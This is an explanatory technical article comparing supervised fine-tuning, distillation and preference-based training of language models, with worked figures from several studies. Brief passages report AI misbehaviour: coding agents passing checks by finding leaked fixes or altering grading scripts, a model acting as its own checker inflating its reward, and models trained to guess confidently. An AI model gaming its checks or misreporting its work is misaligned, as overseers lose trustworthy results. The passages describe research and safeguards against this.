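This study relies on people's ability to compare emails in their own style, so poor judgement can't be the reason for preferring demonstrations here. Comparing may even have been easier for them than writing, but the question is how much a model can learn from their choices.

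### Four emails against 500 comparisons

To test this, Shaikh and colleagues had one writer provide four demonstrations and 500 comparisons. The demonstrations were two emails inviting lab mates for "EYE SCREAM" and two cancelling a seminar. The comparisons were between emails that Mistral wrote.

DPO on comparisons of the original Mistral's emails brought the model no closer to DITTO's performance, even with all 500 comparisons. The comparisons helped when the emails came from a version of Mistral already trained with SFT on the four emails, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500.

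This is the basis for the claim in the paper's introduction that demonstrations are ten times as sample-efficient for individuals, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one writer, and each win rate rests on 20 pairs of emails, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The paper also counts examples rather than minutes, but four short emails surely took less time than 500 choices, so a comparison by time would probably favour demonstrations as well.

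A more serious problem is that the 500 pairs apparently came from fixed versions of the model, while DITTO drew new samples as the model improved. DITTO did much worse without new samples, and the backflip experiments also got poor results when all the comparisons came at the start. A fairer test would have let the writer compare emails from each new version of the model.

Still, early comparisons would provide little information about the writer's style. Suppose the original model writes anything as informal as "EYE SCREAM" once in a million emails. The 1,000 emails in 500 pairs then have about a 0.1% chance of including even one. The writer instead chooses between two polite announcements, perhaps preferring the shorter one, and the model learns to be brief. For the backflip, a slightly better jump was a step towards the goal and led to better clips to compare, but a slightly shorter formal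 email may not be a step towards "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone".

A writer who demonstrates their style wants the model to learn the details of wording, which are mostly of no use when a developer wants correct answers about capitals.

Writers also have existing targets in their sent mail, whereas no such archive exists for Hopper's torques. If these texts lack prompts, software can make them. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), a model rewrites each of a user's paragraphs in ordinary machine prose. The rewritten version becomes the prompt and the original becomes the target, so the user writes nothing new.

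Comparisons can work for personal taste when the available answers already include something the person likes. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) has a user make a few choices within a fixed pool of 20 texts and reports high win rates for the text its method selects. The method doesn't change the model, so it can't produce an answer in a style the pool lacks.

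### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Other researchers have used much larger collections of demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The table gives one result for each of three methods, with averages in points out of 100.

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrations | Result compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An expert wrote them, so they should earn more reward than the model's answers | Average over six tests rose from 59.5 to 61.0 |
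| Sun and van der Schaar | They are good enough for SFT on them to improve the model | Won 93% of comparisons on helpfulness |
| Zhang and colleagues | They are good enough that the model should move further in the direction SFT took it | Average over four tests rose from 30.0 to 32.4 |

Li and colleagues train a reward model to score demonstrations above the language model's own samples, then train the language model to increase that reward. The gain in the table comes from a version that takes less compute and, like DPO, has no separate reward model. It was measured against a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT. Most of the gain could come from self-play itself, since two rounds of SPIN reached practically the same score. Scores on a broad knowledge exam fell by about a point. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average score was 37.3 after SFT, and the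 new method raised it to at most 37.7.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, warn that a reward model trained this way may learn to recognize who wrote an answer rather than judge how good it is. GPT-4 wrote their demonstrations, so phrases it often uses could earn a high score regardless of the answer's content. For DITTO, however, distinguishing the writer's emails from the model's is almost the entire goal.

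To avoid the problem, they train the reward model on samples from the same model before and after SFT, labelling the post-SFT samples as better. The SFT model then writes several answers, and they keep the one with the highest score. GPT-4 judged this about as good as using a reward model trained on human comparisons. It won 42% of the contests and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. The 93% in the table should be read with some caution, because it comes from comparing the best of several answers with ordinary SFT output, and because GPT-4 was judging answers from models trained on its own writing.

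Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, don't train a reward model at all. They use the change that SFT made:

r(x, y) = log [π_SFT(y | x) / π_pretrained(y | x)]

If SFT made an answer five times as probable, the answer's reward is log 5, or 1.61. If SFT halved the probability, the reward is −0.69. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model further in the same direction. Running SFT alone for six passes through the data instead of two lowered the average in the table from 30.0 to 24.2.

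This reward can magnify the effect of bad targets. The labelers answered Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 10%. Suppose the pretrained model gave those answers 50% and 1% of the time, and wrote something else the rest of the time. A perfect SFT model matches the labelers' percentages, so Canberra's reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and Sydney's is log(0.1/0.01) = 2.30. With a KL penalty of 0.5 towards the SFT model, the optimal model after reinforcement learning would answer Sydney 77% of the time. Actual training probably stops well short of that optimum, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations weaken the reward.

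This reward can score answers to new prompts. Zhang and colleagues used prompts from a second dataset but not its answers, much as InstructGPT's last stage used prompts that no labeler had seen. DITTO and SPIN can't do this because they build comparisons only for prompts that have a demonstration.

All these methods get more out of each target response, but they still need some. The reward that scored new prompts came from SFT on 326,000 examples. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports gains even without an SFT stage, but its method also learns the reward from demonstrations. A handful of texts was enough for DITTO partly because Mistral could already follow instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Mistral on the same texts, it won only about 10% of its comparisons with DITTO. They suspect that a few demonstrations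 can't teach a model both a person's style and how to follow instructions.

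## Targets written by other models: imitation, distillation and unknown facts

SFT needs a target for every training prompt, but a person doesn't have to write it. *Deep Research* lists two ways to get targets from language models. In strong-to-weak distillation, a stronger model answers the prompts and a weaker one trains on its answers. In iterative self-evolving, a model trains on its own output, usually after a check removes the bad attempts.

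Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that either people or strong language models may write the targets. The loss is the same in both cases, and only the origin of q, the distribution of targets, differs.

### Keeping the answers that pass a check

Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem in a fraction p of its attempts. Software has it write several solutions, compares each final answer with the right one, and keeps the solutions that match. Developers call this rejection sampling. If π₀ is the model before training, the kept solutions follow the distribution

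q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / p

and incorrect solutions have a probability of zero. Every kept solution is 1/p times as probable under q as under π₀, so the divergence that SFT has to close is

KL(q ‖ π₀) = log(1/p)

The divergence doesn't depend on the length of the solution. If the model already solves the problem half the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats, even for solutions thousands of tokens long. It can be much larger for targets from another writer, because every phrase the model is unlikely to write adds to it.

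| Chance that one attempt is correct | Average number kept from 16 attempts | Chance of keeping at least one | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 99.998% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 81% | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 15% | 4.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | No targets |

Hard problems yield few targets and impossible ones yield none, so the collection is skewed towards what the model already does well unless the developer corrects for this.

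Checking only the final answer also keeps some solutions with bad reasoning. Suppose a model properly solves 20% of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest. It gets another 20% right by luck, so half of the kept solutions are guesses with made-up reasoning.

Programming agents can pass a check by cheating, for example by finding a leaked fix or altering the script that marks their work. IQuest Research warns that such attempts can contaminate SFT data. It searches the recorded attempts with fixed rules and a language model, and discards confirmed cases before training. It also tests the checks by requiring that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails.

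### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models.

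They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Their main dataset was free because people had already posted ChatGPT's answers online. The dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users share their chats, with about 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained the models for one pass over up to 150 million tokens of this data and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's words.

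At first the results looked very good. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On tests with right answers, however, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. This was true for general knowledge, programming and exam questions. The researchers also had ChatGPT write a second, narrower dataset of 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of a test called Natural Questions. The table shows scores on Natural Questions itself.

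| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow dataset closed nearly two thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, while training on the broad dataset widened it.

Format probably explains some of this difference. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. If the reference for a question about the first Harry Potter film is "2001", a model that has learned to chat may reply in a full sentence and get no credit. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a tension between conversational training data and the tests. But format is less likely to explain why scores on exam questions and programming didn't improve.

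The crowd workers were impressed because the imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the original LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time. After 150 million tokens of training this rose to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asks how actor-critic improves on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The imitation's answer has the same introduction, bullet points and summary as ChatGPT's, but Gudibande and colleagues judged it completely inaccurate. It describes REINFORCE as having a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic.

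This fits LIMA's hypothesis about format and style, but it also confirms the concern about LIMA's evaluation that readers can reward better style alone.

Copying style can still be useful, though. The imitation models also produced less toxic text, because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation is a good way to avoid the cost of human-written targets when the base model is already strong. They call the idea that imitation can make up for a weak base model a false promise.

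### Why DeepSeek-R1's solutions taught more

Two years later, imitation produced large gains on problems with right answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also used the model's output as targets for training smaller models.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, with no SFT and therefore no written targets. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A model can therefore learn a great deal without demonstrations when software can check its answers. Someone must still supply the correct final answer to each problem, but that is much less work than writing out a solution.

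R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). To fix this, DeepSeek added SFT, rejection sampling and more reinforcement learning, which produced R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the SFT dataset had about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, including writing and role-playing.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on these 800,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size, the model scored 47.0%.

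Models distilled from R1 probably learned much more than models trained to imitate ChatGPT because of what their targets contained. Both groups trained on text from a stronger model, so that can't explain the difference. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the model gives "408" a probability of 0.05 as an immediate answer. The loss on that token is 3.0 nats, and memorising it doesn't help with other sums. If the target first works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, the model may give each of the three results a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of 0.3 nats. Most of the remaining loss then falls on the words that set out the method, which works for other sums too. A date or a place name has no such working, so a model that doesn't know it can't derive it from the preceding text.

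R1's targets also concentrated on the skills that the tests measured, as the narrow factual dataset did in the 2023 experiment. The student models may also have been better prepared, like the Qwen model in Li, Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which already assigned high probability to mathematical solutions. Nobody has rerun the 2023 experiment varying one of these factors at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

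The score of 72.6% against 47.0% suggests that once one model has found good solutions, training smaller models to copy them can work better than having each smaller model search for its own. This is probably because a small model rarely produces a good solution for reinforcement learning to reward. The result doesn't show that SFT is a better way to learn than reinforcement learning, since R1 needed reinforcement learning to write good solutions. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train R1.

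### Right answers that a model can't support

A factually correct target can still be a bad one. For example, the target for "Where is Benedict located?" might be "Hubbard County", a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining. If the model gives this answer a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 nats and the gradient is nearly as large as it can be.

Training can lower that loss in two ways. The model can memorize this one fact, or it can become more likely to name a plausible county whenever it is asked about a small place. The second change also lowers the loss on questions about other obscure places, so a dataset full of such questions trains the model to guess. Training on these targets also makes the model less likely to say "I don't know", which would have been the honest reply.

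A model that did know where Benedict is would instead learn from the same pair to say what it knows. Whether the target is good therefore depends on what the model knows, which the writer usually can't tell. The problem arises both when labelers look facts up and when stronger models write targets for students that know less. Gudibande and colleagues, who credit the argument to John Schulman of OpenAI and others, suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models for this reason.

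Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing, at least in principle. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", a guess that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 1. The model then maximizes its average reward by answering only when p is above one half. But this requires a scorer that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A reward model trained on the choices of people who prefer confident answers would encourage guessing too.

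### What unknown facts did to PaLM 2

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. They took the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, giving 170 answers per question.

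| Category | Which answers were correct | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer, with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer, with some of the prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
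| Unknown | None | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model could repeat every training answer, and the unknown facts had made it less accurate on new questions.

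The next table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly after training on a single category. The last two columns cover only highly known facts, which the model could answer reliably before fine-tuning.

| Training facts | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, best stopping point | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
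| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes through true but unknown facts, the model got nearly half of these easy questions wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the results after each pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

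The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. It predicts that when half the facts are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run itself, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes, also 4.2 points, though the formula was partly fitted to this run. The same pattern held for types of question absent from training. For instance, learning the locations of obscure places made the model worse at saying who founded a company, which is hard to explain unless the model had learned a general habit.

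One remedy is to stop training early, though the best stopping point may differ between tasks when a developer trains on many at once. Another is to replace the unknown answers with "I don't know". With half the facts unknown, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary model. For most purposes, the drop in wrong answers seems worth the smaller loss of correct ones.

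The best training facts were the ones that the model knew but didn't always produce. Rejection sampling can supply these facts, and it largely avoids the problem of unknown facts because a model's own filtered answers can't include a fact that it never gets right. The problem remains with a stronger teacher, whose answers may contain facts that the model doesn't know.

LIMA's hypothesis is that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches only style. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes the first claim as widely argued. Gekhman and colleagues accept that claim but object to the second. Every training set in the table had the same simple format, yet the choice of facts made a large difference to how well the model used its knowledge.

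Gekhman and colleagues' experiments used one model and short answers, with no other tasks in the training data, so they don't show how much harm a few unknown facts do in a long, varied answer. Other work is consistent with their results. Ghosal and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Gekhman and colleagues also report that the developers of Llama 3 took care to match their targets to what the model had learned in pretraining.

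*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two further findings. The first is that after a model learns new facts, it gives the names in them a higher probability even in unrelated contexts, so it might say "Hubbard County" where this makes no sense. This differs from a general tendency to guess. The second is that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its reply resembles the targets for unknown facts in its training data, which may explain why the "I don't know" targets worked. The paper also criticizes most earlier studies for mixing different types of knowledge during training, which makes their effects hard to separate.

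### A strong model as writer or judge

A developer can use a strong model to write answers or to compare them. Comparing is often easier for people, but language models don't get tired or bored, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that they are often better at writing answers than at judging them. They also argue that a comparison may cost more than an answer, because the model has to read two responses and the prompt. This depends on prices, since reading a token is usually cheaper than writing one. At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues gave for GPT-4o, a comparison cost about half as much as a target response.

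Sharma and colleagues compared three kinds of training data, using the same ShareGPT prompts for each. They fine-tuned one set of models on GPT-3.5's answers, which were the usual targets at the time. They fine-tuned a second set on GPT-3.5's answers to only 10% of the prompts, then used the other 90% for DPO on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had compared. They fine-tuned a third set on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no comparisons.

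GPT-4 then judged each model's answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. Adding training on the comparisons generally raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did at least as well without the comparisons, for every base model. The result was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial targets and judged the comparisons, training on the comparisons added little or nothing.

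Much of the apparent benefit of AI comparisons in earlier work therefore seems to come from using a weak model to write the target responses and a strong one to compare answers. The test favoured the comparisons in one respect, because the same model judged answers in training and graded the results. On the other hand, GPT-4 may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own, which would help the models trained on its answers.

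The researchers illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. With 500,000 samples for each method, copying the teacher beats learning from comparisons of the student's answers, because the student rarely produces an answer as good as the teacher's. R1's students probably beat direct reinforcement learning for a similar reason. This explanation fits the result with GPT-4 in both roles less well, because each of those pairs included an answer from GPT-4.

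Another of their experiments suggests that the base model matters more than which model wrote the compared answers. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its contests after training on comparisons that involved its own answers, and 68.5% after training on comparisons that involved Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won less than 48% of its contests with either set.

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT is also enough when people supply the data. They point out that the gains from human comparisons over human demonstrations are well documented. They suggest that labelers who must write thousands of answers may lack the incentive or knowledge to make them detailed, yet still prefer detailed answers when they compare. GPT-4 writes answers about as good as the ones it prefers, so asking it to write them sacrifices less quality. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, since no people wrote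 or compared answers in their experiments.

### Supervised fine-tuning in 2026

SFT remains a large part of training, but developers often use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. IQuest-Q1's developers used 290 billion tokens for SFT, about 1% of the 29 trillion they used in earlier stages. They then used reinforcement learning to train specialised versions of the model, and combined those versions' skills with a method that needs no target responses.

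In that method, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and a specialised teacher reads it. For each token, the training signal is

log [q(token) / p(token)]

where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's, with a cap on the size of the result. If the student writes "Sydney" with a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is −4.1 and training makes the word less probable. If the student writes "Canberra" with a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is +2.2. The student thus gets corrections on its own mistakes, which ordinary targets don't offer.

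This reduces the reverse divergence. Doing so is usually difficult because q is unknown for the model's own sentences, but a teacher model can calculate q, its probability, for any text.

IQuest Research also gives an example of what SFT can copy by accident. On one long task, the model made 35 errors in its commands because the software required unfamiliar names and parameters. An investigation, done mostly by the model under human supervision, found that most of the training data used a single command format and that some examples contained commands that didn't match their own definitions. The developers cleaned the data, added other formats and trained on 2.35 billion more tokens, but they don't report how far the errors fell.

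In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) compared SFT directly with training on a checker's judgements. They started from Command R7B, a Cohere model that had already undergone SFT on mathematics and code, and trained it on about 56,000 prompts with precise requirements, such as a word limit or a banned word.

DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. The checker, a 20-billion-parameter model, answered them about each response, and the share of yes answers became the reward for reinforcement learning. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote the target responses for SFT.

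| Test | Before training | SFT on the 120B model's answers | Reinforcement learning with the 20B checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 73.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 87.6 | 83.6 | 89.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 35.7 | 31.8 | 39.3 |

SFT gave most of the improvement in following instructions but made the model worse at mathematics. Dash and colleagues explain that SFT forces the model to match particular texts, which can overwrite other skills, while reinforcement learning leaves behaviour unchanged unless the reward penalises it. The training data for both methods contained no mathematics. Adding some to the SFT data might have prevented the damage, but they don't report trying this. The comparison covers only one base model and one kind of task.

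The 20-billion-parameter checker also needed a stronger model to write its lists of questions. When Command R7B wrote them instead of DeepSeek-R1, the instruction-following score reached only 75.1 after 200 training steps, compared with 82.4 with R1's lists. With R1's lists but Command R7B as the checker, the score stayed at 73.8, no better than before training. When the model kept updating as its own checker without safeguards, its score fell to 55.1 within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues explain that such a model can raise its reward by approving more of its answers rather than improving them.

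## The same comparisons used in two ways: a controlled test

Studies that compare RLHF with SFT usually change both the training data and the way the model learns from it. InstructGPT, for instance, learned from rankings that its SFT baseline never trained on. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) kept the data fixed by training language models on the same set of human comparisons, either directly or through a reward model.

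In principle, the reward model shouldn't help. It learns people's preferences only from the comparisons, and the labels it gives to new answers contain no new human judgements. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this precise. Write P for people's preferences, C for the comparisons, R for the reward model fitted to them and L for its labels on new answers. If I(P; C) is the amount of information that C carries about P, then

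I(P; L) ≤ I(P; R) ≤ I(P; C)

Each step can lose information but can't add any. Yet training through a reward model often produces the better language model, and Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source studies that found this. However, Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, describes the direct methods as only "a hair behind" and considers the choice of data far more important than that of algorithm.

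### Fitting a language model to comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which DITTO also uses, is the best-known direct method. It treats β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as an answer's reward and fits these rewards to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, with rewards r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

This is a negative log-likelihood, as in SFT, but of the labelers' choices rather than of a target's words. Its gradient is

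−β σ(r⁻ − r⁺) [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The gradient of the SFT loss is −∇ log π(y\* | x) for a target y\*. A DPO update combines an SFT step towards the preferred answer with the opposite step for the rejected one. Both steps are scaled by the same weight, which is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one.

The loss is easier to interpret with β = 1 and no reference model, because the predicted chance that people prefer y⁺ is then

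π(y⁺ | x) / [π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x)]

Suppose 69% of labelers prefer condolence note A to note B. A model that writes A 69% of the time and B 31% of the time fits these choices perfectly. So does a model that writes A 0.69% of the time, B 0.31% of the time and something else the other 99% of the time. Comparisons determine the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not their size. Lambert reports that, in practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more, and that some of the lost probability may go to answers outside the training data.

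### When both routes lead to the same model

Swamy and colleagues first prove that the two routes should end in the same place. Let Π be the set of language models that training can reach, and let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. Every language model π also defines a reward function, log π(y | x), and 𝓡(Π) is the set of all of these. The first theorem makes four assumptions:

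- 𝓡 = 𝓡(Π), so both routes can represent the same judgements;
- training finds the exact optimum at every stage;
- each optimum is unique;
- there is no reference model, and reinforcement learning maximises the average reward plus the entropy H(π), which is larger when the model spreads its answers more widely.

Let π_direct be the maximum-likelihood fit of a language model to the comparisons, and r̂ the maximum-likelihood reward model. The theorem states that

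π_direct = argmax E[r̂(x, y)] + H(π), over all π in Π

The proof is short. Both fits minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they must find the same function, and r̂(x, y) = log π_direct(y | x). The entropy is the average of −log π(y | x) over the model's answers. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the average, again over the model's answers, of

log π_direct(y | x) − log π(y | x)

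which is −KL(π ‖ π_direct). Its largest value is zero, when π equals π_direct.

In the condolence example, suppose A and B are the only possible replies. The model fitted directly to the comparisons produces A 69% of the time. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons scores A 0.8 higher than B, say 1.2 against 0.4. Reinforcement learning with the entropy term then makes each reply's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, which is 3.32 for A and 1.49 for B, so A's probability is again 69%.

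The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. Another theorem shows that DPO and RLHF have the same solution when the reference model is included. It requires Π to contain the best possible models for the DPO loss, both with and without the reference.

A further result concerns written targets. SPIN, the self-play method that DITTO's developers used as a baseline, trains a model to score demonstrations above its own samples. In a linear version, the loss is simply the sample's reward minus the demonstration's. With a demonstration y\* and a fresh sample y, the expected gradient is

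E[−∇ log π(y\* | x)] + E[∇ log π(y | x)]

The left-hand term is the SFT gradient. The right-hand term is zero:

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all answers always add up to one, so the updates from sampled answers cancel out on average. For example, the model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the third token samples it 60% of the time, and each time training lowers that token's logit by 0.4. The other 40% of the time, the model samples a different token and training raises the logit of "Sydney" by 0.6. The average change is −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Sampling adds computation and noise, but the average update is the same as in SFT.

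This result holds regardless of which models or rewards training can reach, but it requires the linear loss. DITTO's loss weights some samples more than others, so their effects don't necessarily cancel.

### The experiment on Reddit summaries

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes also agree in practice. They used the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study, with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model with SFT on about 117,000 summaries.

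| | Direct ("offline") training | Training through a reward model ("online") |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | About 93,000 comparisons | The same comparisons |
| Starting point | The SFT model | The same SFT model |
| Training algorithm | DPO | DPO |
| Pairs that the model trains on | Summaries that labelers compared | The best and worst of 25 new summaries per post, as ranked by the reward model |

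The reward model was the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a score. It had almost the same structure as the language model and learned from the same comparisons, to match the theorem's assumptions as closely as possible. Both versions used DPO, which removed the usual difference in algorithm. The researchers tuned the offline version carefully, and it scored higher than it had in earlier papers.

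Online training still won by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o on 600 test posts. The lead stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained both versions on smaller fractions of the comparisons. Continuing from the finished DPO model with online training improved it again without any new human data. A second pass of DPO over the original comparisons took as many steps but did not do as well.

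To check that online training wasn't just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, Swamy and colleagues also calculated how well the models met the training objective itself. Online training did better by that measure too.

They write that only the training data differed between the two versions. But according to their appendix, the software also multiplies the logits by ten for online training, to match the low temperature at which the model generated its new summaries. This sharpens the probabilities and changes the size of the updates. It probably doesn't explain the gap, since other studies had found it with other set-ups.

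### Explanations that did not hold up

Since the theorem's conclusion did not hold, at least one of its assumptions must be false for real models. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before proposing their own.

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the model's own summaries is more useful in itself | An argument only: the reward model's labels add no information about people |
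| DPO fails to keep the model close to its starting point | Both versions used the same penalty, and earlier studies that added a stronger one to DPO closed only part of the gap |
| Extra examples make the optimum easier to find, even if they add no information | Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single model |
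| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar ones |

In this test, using extra posts as new prompts and scoring the responses with a reward model added almost nothing. That result may not apply to InstructGPT, which trained on 31,000 prompts that no labeler had seen, because the extra posts came from the same Reddit collection, whereas InstructGPT's customers asked for many kinds of things.

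The test with comparisons from a single model is less convincing. Swamy and colleagues had the SFT model write all the summaries and GPT-4o choose the winners. Online training from the DPO model still helped, but online training from the SFT model did only about as well as ordinary DPO. They call this unsurprising, because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. But the result suggests that part of online training's usual advantage comes from training on the model's own summaries, an explanation they had rejected by argument alone. The result also doesn't quite fit their later claim that the advantage should stay the same in all these variations.

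However, two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, did well with answer pairs written by other models. According to Lambert, their developers took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. So pairs written by the model being trained may help, but they aren't essential.

Swamy and colleagues compared the accuracy of three ways of scoring a summary: a separate score for the whole text, the sum of the language model's log probabilities, and DPO's version of that sum, which subtracts the reference model's. The whole-text score was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and DPO's was the least. The order was the same when each score was used to pick the best of many new summaries. This explains why reward models do better on unfamiliar answers, but not why they do better on familiar ones when trained on the same data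 from the same starting model.

### A judging rule simpler than the answering rule

Their own explanation is a generation–verification gap, in which a rule for judging answers is simpler than a rule for producing them. For example, a prompt might ask for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633. Anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication, but finding it takes a search.

A rule for answering must pick one candidate answer for every number. If the training data has 50 such numbers and 20 candidates for each, there are 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible rules. Comparing two answers for 8,633 gives little information about which candidate is right for 8,651.

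A reward model could instead learn a rule that covers all 50, such as "the two numbers multiply to the number in the prompt". Suppose there are about 1,000 rules this simple, including wrong ones such as "the two numbers add up to the number in the prompt". If each comparison eliminates half of the remaining rules, ten comparisons are enough to find the right one. Each rule also picks out one way of answering, so only about 1,000 of the 10⁶⁵ ways remain possible. Reinforcement learning still has to find the factors, but that takes computation rather than more human judgements.

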